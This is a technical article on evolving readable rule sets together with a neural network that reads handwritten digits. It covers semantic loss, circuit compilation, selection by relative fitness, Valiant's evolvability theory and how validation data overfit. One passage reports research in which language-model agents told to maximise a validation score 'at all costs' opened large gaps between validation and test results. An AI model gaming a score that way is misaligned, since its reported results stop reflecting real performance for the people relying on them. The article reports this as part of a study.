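A single explanation can contain claims that the label doesn't support. With only the rule "a1 implies h", a program that picked the explanation "a1, a2" would push q2 up with a slope of −3.33, even though a2 doesn't affect the decision. With the five-rule target, a random choice among the 28 explanations for h would be wrong 27 times out of 28.

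When the program uses all explanations, the slope of the semantic loss is a weighted average of the slopes that each explanation would give alone. Each explanation counts in proportion to its share of the total weight. In the one-rule example, "a1, a2" has a share of 0.24/0.80 = 0.3, and "a1, not a2" has 0.7. The slope for q2 is then:

0.3 × (−3.33) + 0.7 × 1.43 = −1 + 1 = 0

The two pushes cancel exactly, so the network receives no feedback about an atom that doesn't matter.

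Tsamoura and Michael compared NEUROLOG with ABL, DeepProbLog and NeurASP. DeepProbLog treats the network's outputs as probabilities in a logic program, and NeurASP does much the same with answer set programming, another rule language. Each system trained on 3,000 examples, and the table shows average accuracy and training time over ten runs.

| Task | NEUROLOG | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
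| Add digits in a 2 × 2 grid | 92%, 9 min | 88%, 17 min | 90%, 6 min | 76%, 25 min |
| Evaluate arithmetic, 3 images | 95%, 8 min | 93%, 27 min | 28%, 2 min | 70%, 32 min |
| Evaluate arithmetic, 5 images | 92%, 15 min | timed out | 18%, 4 min | 6%, 41 min |
| Is a given digit among 5 images? | 95%, 7 min | timed out | timed out | 49%, 31 min |
| Chess on a 3 × 3 board | 94%, 60 min | not possible | timed out | 0.3%, 157 min |

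ABL did worst where labels had many explanations. Its accuracy on chess rose from 0.3% to 44% when it was given the locations of the occupied squares, which greatly reduced the number of possible boards. Tsamoura and Michael attribute its low accuracy to its use of a single explanation, and this pattern supports that view. But ABL also has a different training procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of explanations.

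The comparison with NeurASP is weaker evidence about the learning method, because NeurASP also uses semantic loss over all the explanations. Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, blame its timeouts on the original code. They rewrote it and tested both versions on finding a digit among five images. The old version took more than four hours, while the new one took 12 minutes and reached 98% accuracy. DeepProbLog was slow for a similar reason. Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLog*, report that DeepProbLog averaged 0.13 seconds per query on sums of three-digit numbers, while their own software averaged 0.00015 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The 2020 timings are therefore a poor guide to how fast these methods can be.

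Using all explanations also has a weakness when there are very many. Rader and Russo trained networks on photographs of playing cards, with only the sum of the cards' values as a label.

| Cards | Average explanations per label | Training time | Sums correct | Cards recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 6 min | 97% | 98% |
| 3 | 950 | 2 h 6 min | 83% | 94% |
| 4 | 40,130 | 17 h 52 min | 60% | 86% |

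Some decline is inevitable as the number of cards grows, since a single misread card usually makes the sum wrong. But results also varied more between runs. Rader and Russo attribute this variation to the loss, which a network can reduce by fitting any explanation, including a wrong one. Because each explanation counts in proportion to its current weight, an early wrong guess can reinforce itself. A network can also reach the right decisions while consistently misreading the concepts, which is a problem for anyone interpreting the rules.

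Tsamoura and Michael also tested a compromise, neural-guided abduction, which keeps only the explanations closest to the network's current reading. On the chess task, it cut training time from 60 to 36 minutes and reached 93% accuracy, almost as high as with all explanations. It learned more slowly at first, reaching 51% accuracy after 1,000 iterations compared with 74% with all explanations, because the network's early readings were a poor guide to which explanations to keep.

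### Adding up the explanations without listing them

In general, deciding whether a label has any explanation is NP-hard, and counting the explanations is #P-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. With eight atoms this hardly matters, because a program can try all 256 contexts. But with 20 atoms, a rule with two literals would apply in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 contexts.

A program can often avoid listing them all by compiling the formula into a compact circuit that computes shared parts only once. For the label h in the five-rule target, adding up the 28 contexts one by one takes 196 multiplications. The same probability can be written as:

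P(h) = (1 − q1)(1 − q2)(1 − q3)(1 − q4)(1 − r) + r × q7 × (1 − q8)

where r = (1 − q5)(1 − q6) is the probability that p5 and p6 are both false. This version needs only seven multiplications.

NEUROLOG and the system of Thoma and colleagues use circuits called sentential decision diagrams. These consist of "and" and "or" gates, arranged so that the inputs to an "and" never share an atom and the inputs to an "or" are never true together. As Xu and colleagues explain, this arrangement lets a program replace each "and" with multiplication and each "or" with addition. One pass up the circuit then gives the probability and one pass back down gives all the slopes, each in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

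The compilation itself can fail. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that sentential decision diagrams can represent the rules of 4 × 4 Sudoku but not those of the 6 × 6 version, which has about 28 million valid boards. It adds that no known compiler can handle the standard 9 × 9 puzzle. A prioritised list of a few rules is far simpler than Sudoku, but compilation could also fail for policies with many atoms and many interacting exceptions.

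A common shortcut is to split the formula into parts and multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. The result can be badly wrong, but this does not always harm learning. In the same study, networks trained this way recognised close to 99% of the digits in Sudoku puzzles. They did much worse at arithmetic, where nearly half of the runs failed to converge.

The study suggests that the difference comes from intermediate symbols, such as the digit carried from one column to the next, which neighbouring parts of the formula must agree on. The policies that Thoma and colleagues evolve have no intermediate symbols, but the chained rules of full Machine Coaching do, so the shortcut might work less well for those rules. An approximation that preserved more of the links between the parts matched exact compilation wherever exact compilation was feasible.

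### Caching and parallel training

Evolution multiplies the computation needed for training. Each offspring's network trains on the 20,000 examples five times in batches of 2,000, which makes 50 weight updates per network and 1,900 for a generation of 38.

The explanations depend only on the rules and the label, not on the images. With two possible labels, a rule set needs at most two formulas, however many examples there are. The original NeurASP code computed the explanations separately for every example. For a task with 30,000 pairs of digits and 19 possible sums, Rader and Russo cut the number of calls to the logic solver from 30,000 to 19 by storing the explanations for each label.

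Thoma and colleagues store both the results of abduction and the sequence of additions and multiplications that each circuit requires. When a formula first appears in a batch, the program goes through its circuit and records this sequence. For the remaining examples with that formula, it repeats the recorded operations with new network outputs. Recording the operations also allows the calculation to run on the GPU alongside the network, which avoids moving data to and from the main processor.

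They also train several networks at once on one GPU, which is possible because the networks are small. To measure the benefit, they trained 100 organisms without evolution for each of ten policies and ran the whole test twice. Caching shortened training at every level of parallelism. Running more networks at once also shortened training, but the gains levelled off after about five. The main experiments used four at a time.

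### Making the rules differentiable instead

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic instead of abduction. In fuzzy logic, statements can be partly true, and arithmetic operations replace "and" and "or". A common choice is to compute "x and y" as xy, and "x or y" as x + y − xy.

Xu and colleagues object that the result then depends on how the formula is written. In the one-rule policy, "a1" and "(a1 and a2) or (a1 and not a2)" are logically equivalent, and semantic loss gives both a probability of 0.80. With the fuzzy operations, the first has the value 0.80, but the second has 0.24 + 0.56 − 0.24 × 0.56 = 0.67. Training on the second would also push q2 down, although a2 is irrelevant. When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of the statement "exactly one class is correct", one always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network a usable signal.

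Fuzzy logic of this kind makes given rules differentiable, but other methods use gradients to choose the rules themselves. *ANDRE* (2026) gives each possible condition three probabilities, which are that the rule includes it, includes its negation or leaves it out. Gradient descent adjusts these probabilities without a template for the rule, and extra loss terms push the result towards a definite rule that a person can read.

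Some recent systems learn rules directly from raw data. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) notes that ∂ILP needed a pretrained network to turn raw input into symbols. Its own system, NeurRL, does not need one because it combines clustering and rule learning in one differentiable model. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) explains that NeurRL stores its rules as a table of numbers during training. Afterwards, it includes an atom in a rule if the corresponding number exceeds a threshold. The rule a person reads is therefore a rounded version of the trained rule, and the two may behave differently. An evolved policy does not have this problem because it uses the same rules in training and in its final decisions.

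*XLOG* comes closest to what Thoma and colleagues set out to do. In one of its experiments, rules for recognising events in surveillance video are learned together with a small network that detects whether two people are close to each other. The network is trained without distance labels. Its only feedback comes from how well the candidate rules that use it explain the recorded events.

### Learning logic programs beside a network

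Other systems keep the rules discrete but search for them with methods from inductive logic programming, a field that learns logical rules from examples. MetaAbd uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden symbols in the raw data and updating the network and logic program to fit them. NeuralFastLAS (2023) trains its network with semantic loss while learning how probable different candidate rules are, so it can consider several candidates while training one network. Evolution trains a separate network for each candidate.

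Thoma and colleagues did not test their system against MetaAbd, NSIL or NeuralFastLAS, because the rule formats and assumptions differ too much for a direct comparison. It is therefore unknown whether evolution finds good rules more reliably than those systems do, or how the computing requirements compare.

A newer approach uses a model that can already recognise the relevant concepts. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025) uses a multimodal language model, trained on both text and images, to extract symbolic facts from a small number of texts or images. Such models did poorly at finding the rules themselves, even with step-by-step reasoning, so the method corrects the extracted facts and passes them to an inductive logic programming system, which finds the rules.

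A pretrained model would remove most of the difficulty that joint training is meant to overcome for handwritten digits. Evolving rules and a network together makes more sense for concepts that no existing model recognises and nobody has labelled.

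## Choosing survivors on validation data

Once every offspring has a trained network, the algorithm keeps one organism and discards the rest. Luck can distort this choice, because training may leave a good rule set with a poor network, and a poor organism may happen to do well on the examples used for the comparison.

### Scoring an offspring against its parent

Thoma and colleagues run the parent and the offspring on the same 2,000 validation examples and compare their decisions one by one. Each pair of decisions earns a score:

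| Parent's decision | Offspring correct | Offspring abstains | Offspring wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Abstains | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The total is the offspring's relative fitness. Suppose the parent abstains on 42 examples that the offspring answers, 30 of them correctly and 12 wrongly. If the offspring also corrects five of the parent's mistakes and changes nothing else, its relative fitness is 30 − 12 + 5 = 23.

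Abstaining scores one point more than a wrong answer, unless the parent was correct, in which case both lose a point. Without this difference, there would be no penalty for guessing instead of abstaining. In the five-rule target from earlier sections, about 636 of the 2,000 validation examples have the label h and 1,364 have the label not h. The first parent has no rules, so it abstains on all of them. If only correct answers counted, an offspring that always answered h would gain 636 points, but under this table it loses 728. One that always answered not h would still gain 728, and some runs get stuck this way.

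The table has an odd property. A change from wrong to correct earns one point, but the same change by way of an abstention earns two. Relative fitness is therefore not the difference between two absolute scores, and three organisms can each beat the one before them in a circle:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organism A | correct | wrong | abstains |
| Organism B | wrong | abstains | correct |
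| Organism C | abstains | correct | wrong |

A, B and C each get exactly one example right, yet B scores +1 against A, C scores +1 against B, and A scores +1 against C. Such a cycle can't happen with rules alone, because mutations only add rules, so an offspring never abstains where its parent answered. With a network, an offspring can abstain there, because training may change the network's output for an image and produce a context that no rule covers. The problem fades as abstentions disappear, since relative fitness is then the change in the number of correct answers.

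### Drawing the survivor

The algorithm sorts the offspring using a threshold t. An offspring is beneficial if its relative fitness is above t, detrimental if it is below −t, and neutral otherwise. If there are any beneficial offspring, the algorithm draws one of them at random, with these probabilities:

probability of offspring i = fᵢᵏ / (sum of fⱼᵏ over all beneficial offspring)

Here f is relative fitness, and k controls how strongly the draw favours the fittest. Thoma and colleagues set k = 2. If two beneficial offspring have fitness 10 and 30, their squares are 100 and 900, so their probabilities of being drawn are 0.1 and 0.9. With k = 1, the probabilities would be 0.25 and 0.75.

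If no offspring is beneficial, the algorithm picks a neutral one at random, with equal probability. If none is neutral either, it picks the least detrimental. The parent is never a candidate, so a generation can end with a worse organism than it started with.

Thoma and colleagues set t = 0, so a net gain of one example in 2,000 makes an offspring beneficial. This matters little when one mutation is much better than the rest. If one offspring gains 40 points and ten others gain 4 points each by luck, the first is drawn with probability 1,600 / 1,760, or 91%. Late in a run, when few mutations bring large gains, luck has much more influence on the draw.

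### Why a clone may not be neutral

In the rules-only system of Markos and colleagues, a clone always has a relative fitness of zero, so at least one offspring is always neutral. Retraining the network removes this guarantee.

Suppose retraining a clone changes 20 of its decisions, and each change is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one. The clone is neutral only if exactly ten changes go each way, which has a probability of about 18%. It is beneficial 41% of the time and detrimental 41% of the time, even though its rules are the same as before. If all 38 offspring varied independently in this way, the best would gain about ten correct decisions on average, or half a percentage point of validation accuracy, but would be no better on new data.

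Adding the parent to the candidates without retraining it would restore the guarantee. Its relative fitness would be zero by definition. The only drawback would be that a run could no longer escape a local optimum by accepting a worse organism.

### Valiant's theory of evolvability

The selection rule comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asked in *Evolvability* (2009) which functions evolution can find in a realistic time, with a realistic population and without improbable luck.

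In this theory, an organism is a function r that answers +1 or −1 to each input x, and the ideal function f gives the best answer. The organism's performance is the correlation between the two:

Perf(r) = sum over all x of f(x) × r(x) × D(x)

D(x) is the probability of meeting input x. Performance runs from −1 to 1 and equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an organism that is right 90% of the time has a performance of 0.8. Evolution can only estimate this value from a sample of s inputs.

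Each generation, the algorithm compares a limited set of mutations with the current organism. A mutation is beneficial if its estimated performance is higher than the organism's by at least a tolerance t. Otherwise, it is neutral if its estimated performance is no more than t below the organism's. The tolerance has to be large enough for the sample to distinguish a real improvement from no improvement.

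A class of functions is evolvable if a single mutation scheme, from any starting point and for every target in the class, reaches a performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. The number of mutations, samples and generations can each grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and n, where n is the number of input variables. This limit rules out exponential growth such as 2ⁿ, which is about a quadrillion for 50 variables, whereas n² is 2,500.

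Evolution learns only how well each organism does overall. An ordinary learning algorithm can look at individual examples and work out what went wrong.

### Conjunctions can evolve and parity cannot

Monotone conjunctions are functions such as "x1 and x2 and x3", with no negated variables. Valiant proves that they are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. The mutations add, remove or replace a variable.

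Suppose the target is "x1 and x2 and x3" and the organism starts with an empty conjunction, which is always true and so is wrong on 7/8 of inputs. Adding x4, which has nothing to do with the target, reduces the error to 1/2, because the organism no longer answers "true" every time. Replacing x4 with x1 reduces the error to 3/8, adding x2 reduces it to 1/8, and adding x3 reduces it to zero. Selection can follow these steps because each one measurably reduces the error.

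Parity functions have no such path of gradual improvement. An odd parity function is true when an odd number of the variables in some hidden subset are true. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that gets all but one of the variables right scores no better than a completely wrong one. Valiant shows that no representation or mutation scheme can make parity evolvable over uniformly distributed inputs. Ordinary algorithms can learn parity from examples, so evolvability is narrower than learnability.

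This distinction matters little with only eight atoms. A new rule for a single context covers 1/256 of the inputs, enough for its effect to be detectable with 2,000 examples, so a rule set could build up even a parity function one context at a time. With 20 atoms, few samples of that size would contain even one example that such a rule affects.

A polynomial bound can also be too large to be practical. Valiant's proof for conjunctions uses t⁻³ examples per comparison, where the tolerance t shrinks as n/ε grows. For n = 8 variables and ε = 1/8, that is at least 2³⁹ examples, or about 550 billion, so the theorem doesn't explain why 2,000 were enough for Thoma and colleagues.

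### Evolution as a series of questions

Vitaly Feldman proved that, within polynomial limits, a class of functions is evolvable exactly when an algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries alone. As Feldman and Valiant explain in *The Learning Power of Evolution*, such a query measures how strongly a chosen function g correlates with the hidden target f. It returns an estimate of the average of f(x) × g(x), accurate to within a set tolerance.

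One direction is easy to see, since measuring an organism's performance is itself such a query. The other, more surprising direction is that a suitable set of mutations can carry out any algorithm that uses only these queries.

General statistical queries can measure any property of the labelled examples, such as how often x3 is true and the label is +1. This generality makes little difference when the distribution of inputs is fixed, and every class known to be learnable from statistical queries is then also evolvable. It does matter if a single mutation scheme has to work for every distribution, and Feldman proved that decision lists are not evolvable in this stronger sense.

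A decision list is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. A prioritised rule set, read from the bottom up, is a decision list with longer conditions. This result therefore means that no mutation scheme scored by correlation can evolve every such rule set under every distribution of inputs. Loizos Michael, who later worked on the 2026 framework, had already shown how to evolve decision lists over uniform inputs using a different measure of fitness.

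### What carries over to rules with a network

The framework differs from Valiant's model in several ways, some of which are harmless. In *Robustness of Evolvability*, Feldman (2009) proves that a fixed tolerance is as powerful as one that changes during the run. He also shows that any class learnable from correlational queries can evolve under any selection rule that gives clearly better mutations at least a slight advantage, provided evolution starts from a suitable fixed organism. Drawing survivors in proportion to fitness and starting from an empty policy roughly match these conditions.

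The measure of fitness matters more. Feldman shows that when organisms can give answers between −1 and 1, more classes are evolvable with squared error than with correlation. If an abstention counts as 0, correlation rewards a change from wrong to correct twice as much as a change from wrong to abstaining. The framework's score table gives one point for either change, so theorems about correlation apply to it directly only once there are no more abstentions.

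Other parts of Valiant's theory don't apply to the framework. The framework's tolerance is zero, but Valiant requires one above zero. It can accept a detrimental offspring, whereas Valiant limits how much performance can fall in any generation. It also uses the same 2,000 examples throughout instead of drawing a separate sample for each organism. Its networks learn from individual labelled examples, which Valiant's model of evolution doesn't allow. The impossibility results therefore don't strictly apply to the whole system either.

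Even when a class is evolvable, the theory guarantees only that some mutation scheme works. Nobody has proved that cloning, adding and simplifying rules will reach a good policy in a reasonable number of generations, even without a network, so the case for the framework depends on its experiments.

### What validation can catch

A validation set can reveal that an organism has overfit its training data. Overfitting may be the main problem for an ordinary network trained on a few hundred photographs, but there is less of it to detect in the framework's experiments.

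Thoma and colleagues took the training and validation images from the same part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and don't mention separating them further. That part has about 12,700 images of 1s and 2s to fill 160,000 image positions in the 20,000 training rows. If the images were picked at random, the network has trained on nearly every image in the validation set. For the five-rule target, the training data also covers all 88 labelled contexts. In that case, validation mainly tests the network on familiar images in new combinations. The test set uses images from a separate part of MNIST, so it also measures how well the network reads unfamiliar handwriting.

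Validation can't detect errors that affect the training and validation sets equally, such as a systematic mistake in the labels. It also can't show whether a correct decision came from a correct reading of the images. It can't measure how much of the winning policy's score was luck, because the score includes that luck.

This last problem can be large. In Markos and colleagues' experiment, the evolutionary coach did 14 percentage points worse on new examples. The whole loss came from selection, because the coach had no network to train and used its labelled examples only to choose between rule sets.

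### The luck of the best of 19,000

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured accuracy is likely to stray from the true one. For one organism, chosen before anyone looks at the n validation examples:

probability of an error above δ ≤ 2 × exp(−2nδ²)

With M organisms, the probability that at least one has such an error is at most M times as large. This is the union bound. Setting the result equal to a small probability α and solving for δ gives:

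δ = √(ln(2M/α) / (2n))

A run of 500 generations with 38 offspring each produces 19,000 organisms. With n = 2,000 and α = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(760,000) / 4,000) = 0.058, or about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a single organism. The margin grows slowly with the number of organisms, M, because M appears only inside the logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

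Hoeffding's inequality is also pessimistic for very accurate organisms, because the score of an organism that is nearly always right varies less than the score of one that is right half the time. The tighter Chernoff bound accounts for this. If one of 19,000 organisms fixed in advance scores 99% on the validation set, the Chernoff bound puts its true accuracy at 97.4% or higher, with 95% confidence.

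### Why adaptive search weakens the bound

These calculations require all 19,000 organisms to be fixed before anyone sees the validation scores. But in evolution, the scores determine which organism survives, and the survivor determines which organisms exist in the next generation. If the scores had been slightly different, the search would have produced different candidates, and the bound has to cover those too.

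*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a system that repeatedly edits the software around a language model, using validation results to guide later edits. Its bound has the same form as the one above, but M includes every candidate the search could have produced, whatever feedback it received.

In the framework, validation data affect later generations only through the choice of survivor. With 38 offspring per generation, there are 38 possible organisms in the first generation, 38² in the second, and so on. The table shows the resulting margins for 2,000 examples and α = 0.05.

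| Organisms the bound must cover | M | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 1 | 3.0 |
| 19,000, fixed in advance | 19,000 | 5.8 |
| All that could arise in 10 generations | about 38¹⁰ | 10.0 |
| All that could arise in 500 generations | about 38⁵⁰⁰ | 67.5 |
| All policies with five rules | 13,122⁵ | 11.3 |

A margin of 67.5 points is useless, but the validation scores are probably off by less, because the bound covers the worst possible search and most searches are far from it. For example, offspring resemble their parents, so they tend to get the same examples right by luck.

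The last row shows an advantage of short rule sets. Each of the eight atoms can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, and there are two possible conclusions, so there are 2 × 3⁸ = 13,122 possible rules. There are therefore 13,122⁵ possible lists of five rules, however long the search runs. The margin is valid if someone removes the dead rules, retrains the network from scratch on the training data and then measures the resulting organism. If that organism scores 99% on the validation set, the Chernoff version gives a true accuracy of about 95% or more.

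*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested the same idea on language-model agents that design machine learning systems. One agent searched for a good design using validation scores. Another then tried to reproduce the design from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), without access to the validation data. The reproduction came within 5% of the original's performance, or did better, in 38 of 41 cases. A design that can be reproduced from so little information can't depend heavily on details of the validation set.

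### How much overfitting occurs

The size of the validation set makes a large difference. Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues (2006), in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, evolved small programs to classify medical, financial and other data. Each run evolved a population of 1,000 programs for 100 generations. They used validation data only to choose the final program, and evaluated on it only the programs in each generation that had the best trade-offs between accuracy and size. The table shows their error rates and the approximate number of validation examples, calculated from the size of each dataset.

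| Dataset | Validation examples | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar signals | 104 | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Breast cancer | 208 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 228 | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| German credit | 297 | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Contraceptive choice | 437 | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| Spam | 1,366 | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The gap was largest with the fewest validation examples and almost vanished with the most. Gagné and colleagues suspect that they still tested too many programs on the validation data, so that some won by chance.

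Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found the same pattern when language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 selection examples, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new examples. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The score often rose when accuracy on new examples had not. In one test that started from a good instruction and used 16 examples, the score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on new examples fell by 2.2.

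Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting with larger validation sets. Their agents searched for up to several hundred iterations, with at least 5,000 validation examples per task, and validation and test scores stayed close. But when the agents could read the validation examples and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs, the two scores differed by more than 10% in 38 of 102 recorded results. Evolution in the framework is closer to the first case, because its networks never train on validation data.

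The framework's own results also suggest little overfitting. A run stops when an organism gets at least 99% of the validation examples right, and the median organism at the end of a run got 99.2% of the test examples right. This is probably because the task is small, so the validation set contains many examples of each labelled context and a rule can't gain much from one lucky example. The 14-point gap in the earlier experiment is a better guide to what could happen with more atoms and fewer examples.

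Evidence from other kinds of evolved programs is mixed. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) evolves plain-language rules for rewriting programming tasks so that a language model can solve them. When the search started without any rules, as the framework does, the evolved rules improved training accuracy but didn't generalise to the test set. *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2026) reports that some programs evolved by a language model worked well on new data even though they used many input features. The study suggests that the model's prior knowledge and the discrete nature of selection discouraged overfitting. The framework uses random mutations, which don't draw on prior knowledge, so this explanation would apply to it only in part.

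### Reducing the effect of luck

The most direct remedy is to use new validation examples in every generation, as Valiant's theory assumes. This would be easy for the framework's synthetic tasks, because a program generates the labels. For hospital records, 500 generations with 2,000 new examples each would require a million labelled cases. Hu and Tang tried fresh examples in one setting, with three runs, and found no increase in the final gain.

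One possible reason is an effect they call lock-in. When a search reuses the same examples, an organism that won by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat it. The search can therefore accept fewer new candidates. The framework probably suffers less from this because the parent never competes with its offspring. One of them replaces it even if none matches its score.

Stricter acceptance rules were also disappointing. When Hu and Tang required improvements to be statistically significant, they lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on one task. Choosing a candidate on half the examples and confirming it on the other half did no better overall than accepting every apparent improvement. The equivalent change in the framework would be to raise t above zero, which would filter out some lucky clones but also some useful rules that cover only a few contexts.

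Researchers can also limit how much information the search gets from the validation data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout through which the search gets its scores. It compares a candidate's training score with its validation score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the validation examples. Otherwise, it returns the validation score with random noise added. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad candidates this method can handle grows only with the square of the number of validation examples.

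Bertran and colleagues went further and told the agent only whether each new design beat the best so far. This one bit of feedback worked as well as the full score on all eight of their tasks. The framework needs more than one bit because it draws survivors in proportion to their fitness, but a version that always kept the best organism could use the same method.

A small set of untouched examples is enough for an unbiased final measurement, so none of these methods is needed for that alone. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 such examples, which removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The framework uses its test set for this purpose.

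A third set can also help choose the final organism. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that compete in machine learning contests, attributes part of their overfitting to using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final entry. It cites earlier experiments in which choosing entries by their test scores would have raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure probably overstates the damage, because an entry chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on the test.

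The framework returns the last organism in the lineage, even if an ancestor did better. This makes no difference when a run stops at 99%, but a run that reaches 500 generations could end just after a step that lowered performance. Wang and colleagues compared the last version with the one that had the best validation score. On test data, the version with the best validation score did at least as well in 15 of 18 runs, with gains of up to 6.8 points, and was never more than 1.6 points worse. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) likewise found that choosing the final program on validation data improved test results for every search strategy tested.

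Preferring shorter solutions helps people who have to read them, even if accuracy stays the same. In Gagné and colleagues' experiments on the breast cancer data, ordinary evolution produced programs averaging 83 elements. Validation reduced this to 34, and adding a preference for the shorter of two equally accurate programs reduced it to 7. Test error stayed between 3.3% and 3.4%.

### New examples and new conditions

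All these remedies assume that the policy will face the same conditions in use as it did during the search. Held-out examples are new cases from the same source, while held-out conditions are cases from a different source, such as another hospital, machine or season.

If evolution had found only the first two rules for the hallway heater from the first section, the policy would be right on 95 of the 100 cold evenings in the owner's records. It would fail only on the five when the window was open and there was frost. More validation data from the same winter would only measure that 95% more precisely. In a harsher winter, with an open window and frost on half the evenings, the same policy would be right only half the time.

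Wang and colleagues tested their system under both kinds of change. They developed it on Python programming tasks, and its best version solved 42.3% of newer Python tasks, compared with 39.2% for the best competing method. On still newer tasks in five languages, that version solved 37.7% and the best competing method solved 29.3%, so its lead grew from about 3 points to more than 8. Some of the decline in its score came from harder tasks, since the original software also did worse on the new languages.

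*MOSAIC* (2026) reports a similar test of evolved processor designs. It used seven demanding programs in the search and then measured the designs on three others. Designs from earlier methods ran 1.0% to 2.4% slower on the new programs, relative to their speed on the search programs, while those from its own method ran 0.3% slower.

Thoma and colleagues' test set contains new images, but its contexts come from the same uniform distribution as those in the validation set, and the same hidden policy labels them. The datasets leave out some contexts because that policy abstains on them. An evolved policy could meet these contexts in use, and its test score does not show what it would decide there.

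## The joint learning experiment: accuracy, cost and stuck runs

Thoma and colleagues tested the complete method on 30 randomly generated target policies over eight atoms. They built five datasets for each policy, giving 150 runs. Most runs succeeded, but a minority got stuck because the network had stopped distinguishing the digits and selection still favored it.

### Set-up and results

Each dataset had 20,000 examples for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Each example was a row of handwritten 1s and 2s, labelled with the target's decision.

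The network had two convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns in an image, and three fully connected ones. It processed the eight images one at a time, using the same weights for each. Every offspring trained for five epochs (full passes through the training data). A run ended when the surviving organism reached at least 99% accuracy on the validation examples, or after 500 generations.

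| Decisions on the test set | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99.2% | 94.4% | 10.9 points |
| Abstained | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3 points |
| Wrong | 0.5% | 5.3% | 11.0 points |

The median partly reflects the stopping rule. Successful runs stop soon after they pass 99%, so the median shows that the typical run got that far, but not how much further it could have gone.

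The mean is almost five points lower because some runs ended much worse. Thoma and colleagues attribute this to "a very small percentage" of runs that were still stuck at the end, but their figures suggest a larger share. If every run either succeeded with 99.2% correct or failed at one common lower accuracy, about 16% of the runs (24 of 150) would have to fail, with an accuracy of about 70%, to produce the reported mean and standard deviation. This estimate is rough because the accuracy of real failures must vary, but about one run in six probably ended well short of the target.

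In a typical run, the first organism abstains on everything. As evolution adds rules, abstentions fall and correct decisions rise. Wrong decisions also rise at first, then fall almost to zero as later rules correct earlier ones. Their median stays below 15%. Thoma and colleagues attribute the early rise to greedy selection, which keeps only one organism per generation.

In the earlier experiment without a network, Markos and colleagues found that many wrong decisions persisted to the end. They suggest that each new rule probably introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. The smaller number of atoms may explain why the later system did better.

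### The price of interpretability

For comparison, Thoma and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each of the same 150 datasets. These networks had the same image-reading layers, followed by a layer of 64 units and an output layer that gave the decision directly. After 100 epochs, their median accuracy was above 98% on the training, validation and test data. Some of them also failed to learn properly, so accuracy varied widely between datasets.

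Evolution needed far more training than the ordinary network to reach a similar median. Each generation trains the 22 to 38 offspring calculated earlier for five epochs each. That adds up to 110 to 190 epochs, more than the ordinary network's entire training. The table gives the totals for longer runs.

| Training | Epochs | Compared with the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100 | 1 × |
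| One generation | 110–190 | 1.1–1.9 × |
| 74 generations | 8,140–14,060 | 81–141 × |
| 500 generations | 55,000–95,000 | 550–950 × |

One of the published runs took 74 generations. These totals count passes through the data rather than running time. An epoch takes longer when the program calculates the semantic loss, although caching and parallel training offset some of the extra time.

Most of the training goes into networks that selection then discards. If the surviving organism inherited its parent's weights in each of 74 generations, its network would have trained for only 370 epochs. The remaining thousands of epochs trained the networks of its rejected siblings and its ancestors' rejected siblings.

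Thoma and colleagues call the extra computation the "price of interpretability". Other researchers have used that phrase for a loss of accuracy, worse groupings of data or lower financial returns. Here it refers to computing time, since the typical accuracy is about the same. Thoma and colleagues argue that the extra computation produces rules that experts can inspect, change and check against what they know. They consider this worth the added time in areas such as medical diagnosis, credit decisions and criminal justice.

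The experiment measures the extra computation that evolution needs more carefully than the benefit. A test accuracy of 99% doesn't show how many rules the final policy has or whether they resemble the target's. The comparison may also understate the extra computation, because the ordinary network got only one attempt per dataset. Ten fresh attempts, with the best one chosen on validation data, would take 1,000 epochs, fewer than evolution uses in ten generations, and would probably avoid many of the network's failures.

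### How a network stops telling digits apart

Thoma and colleagues say a run is in a "stuck state" when it reaches partial accuracy and then stops improving for many generations. About 15% of runs were in this state at any given time, and the share fell as evolution continued.

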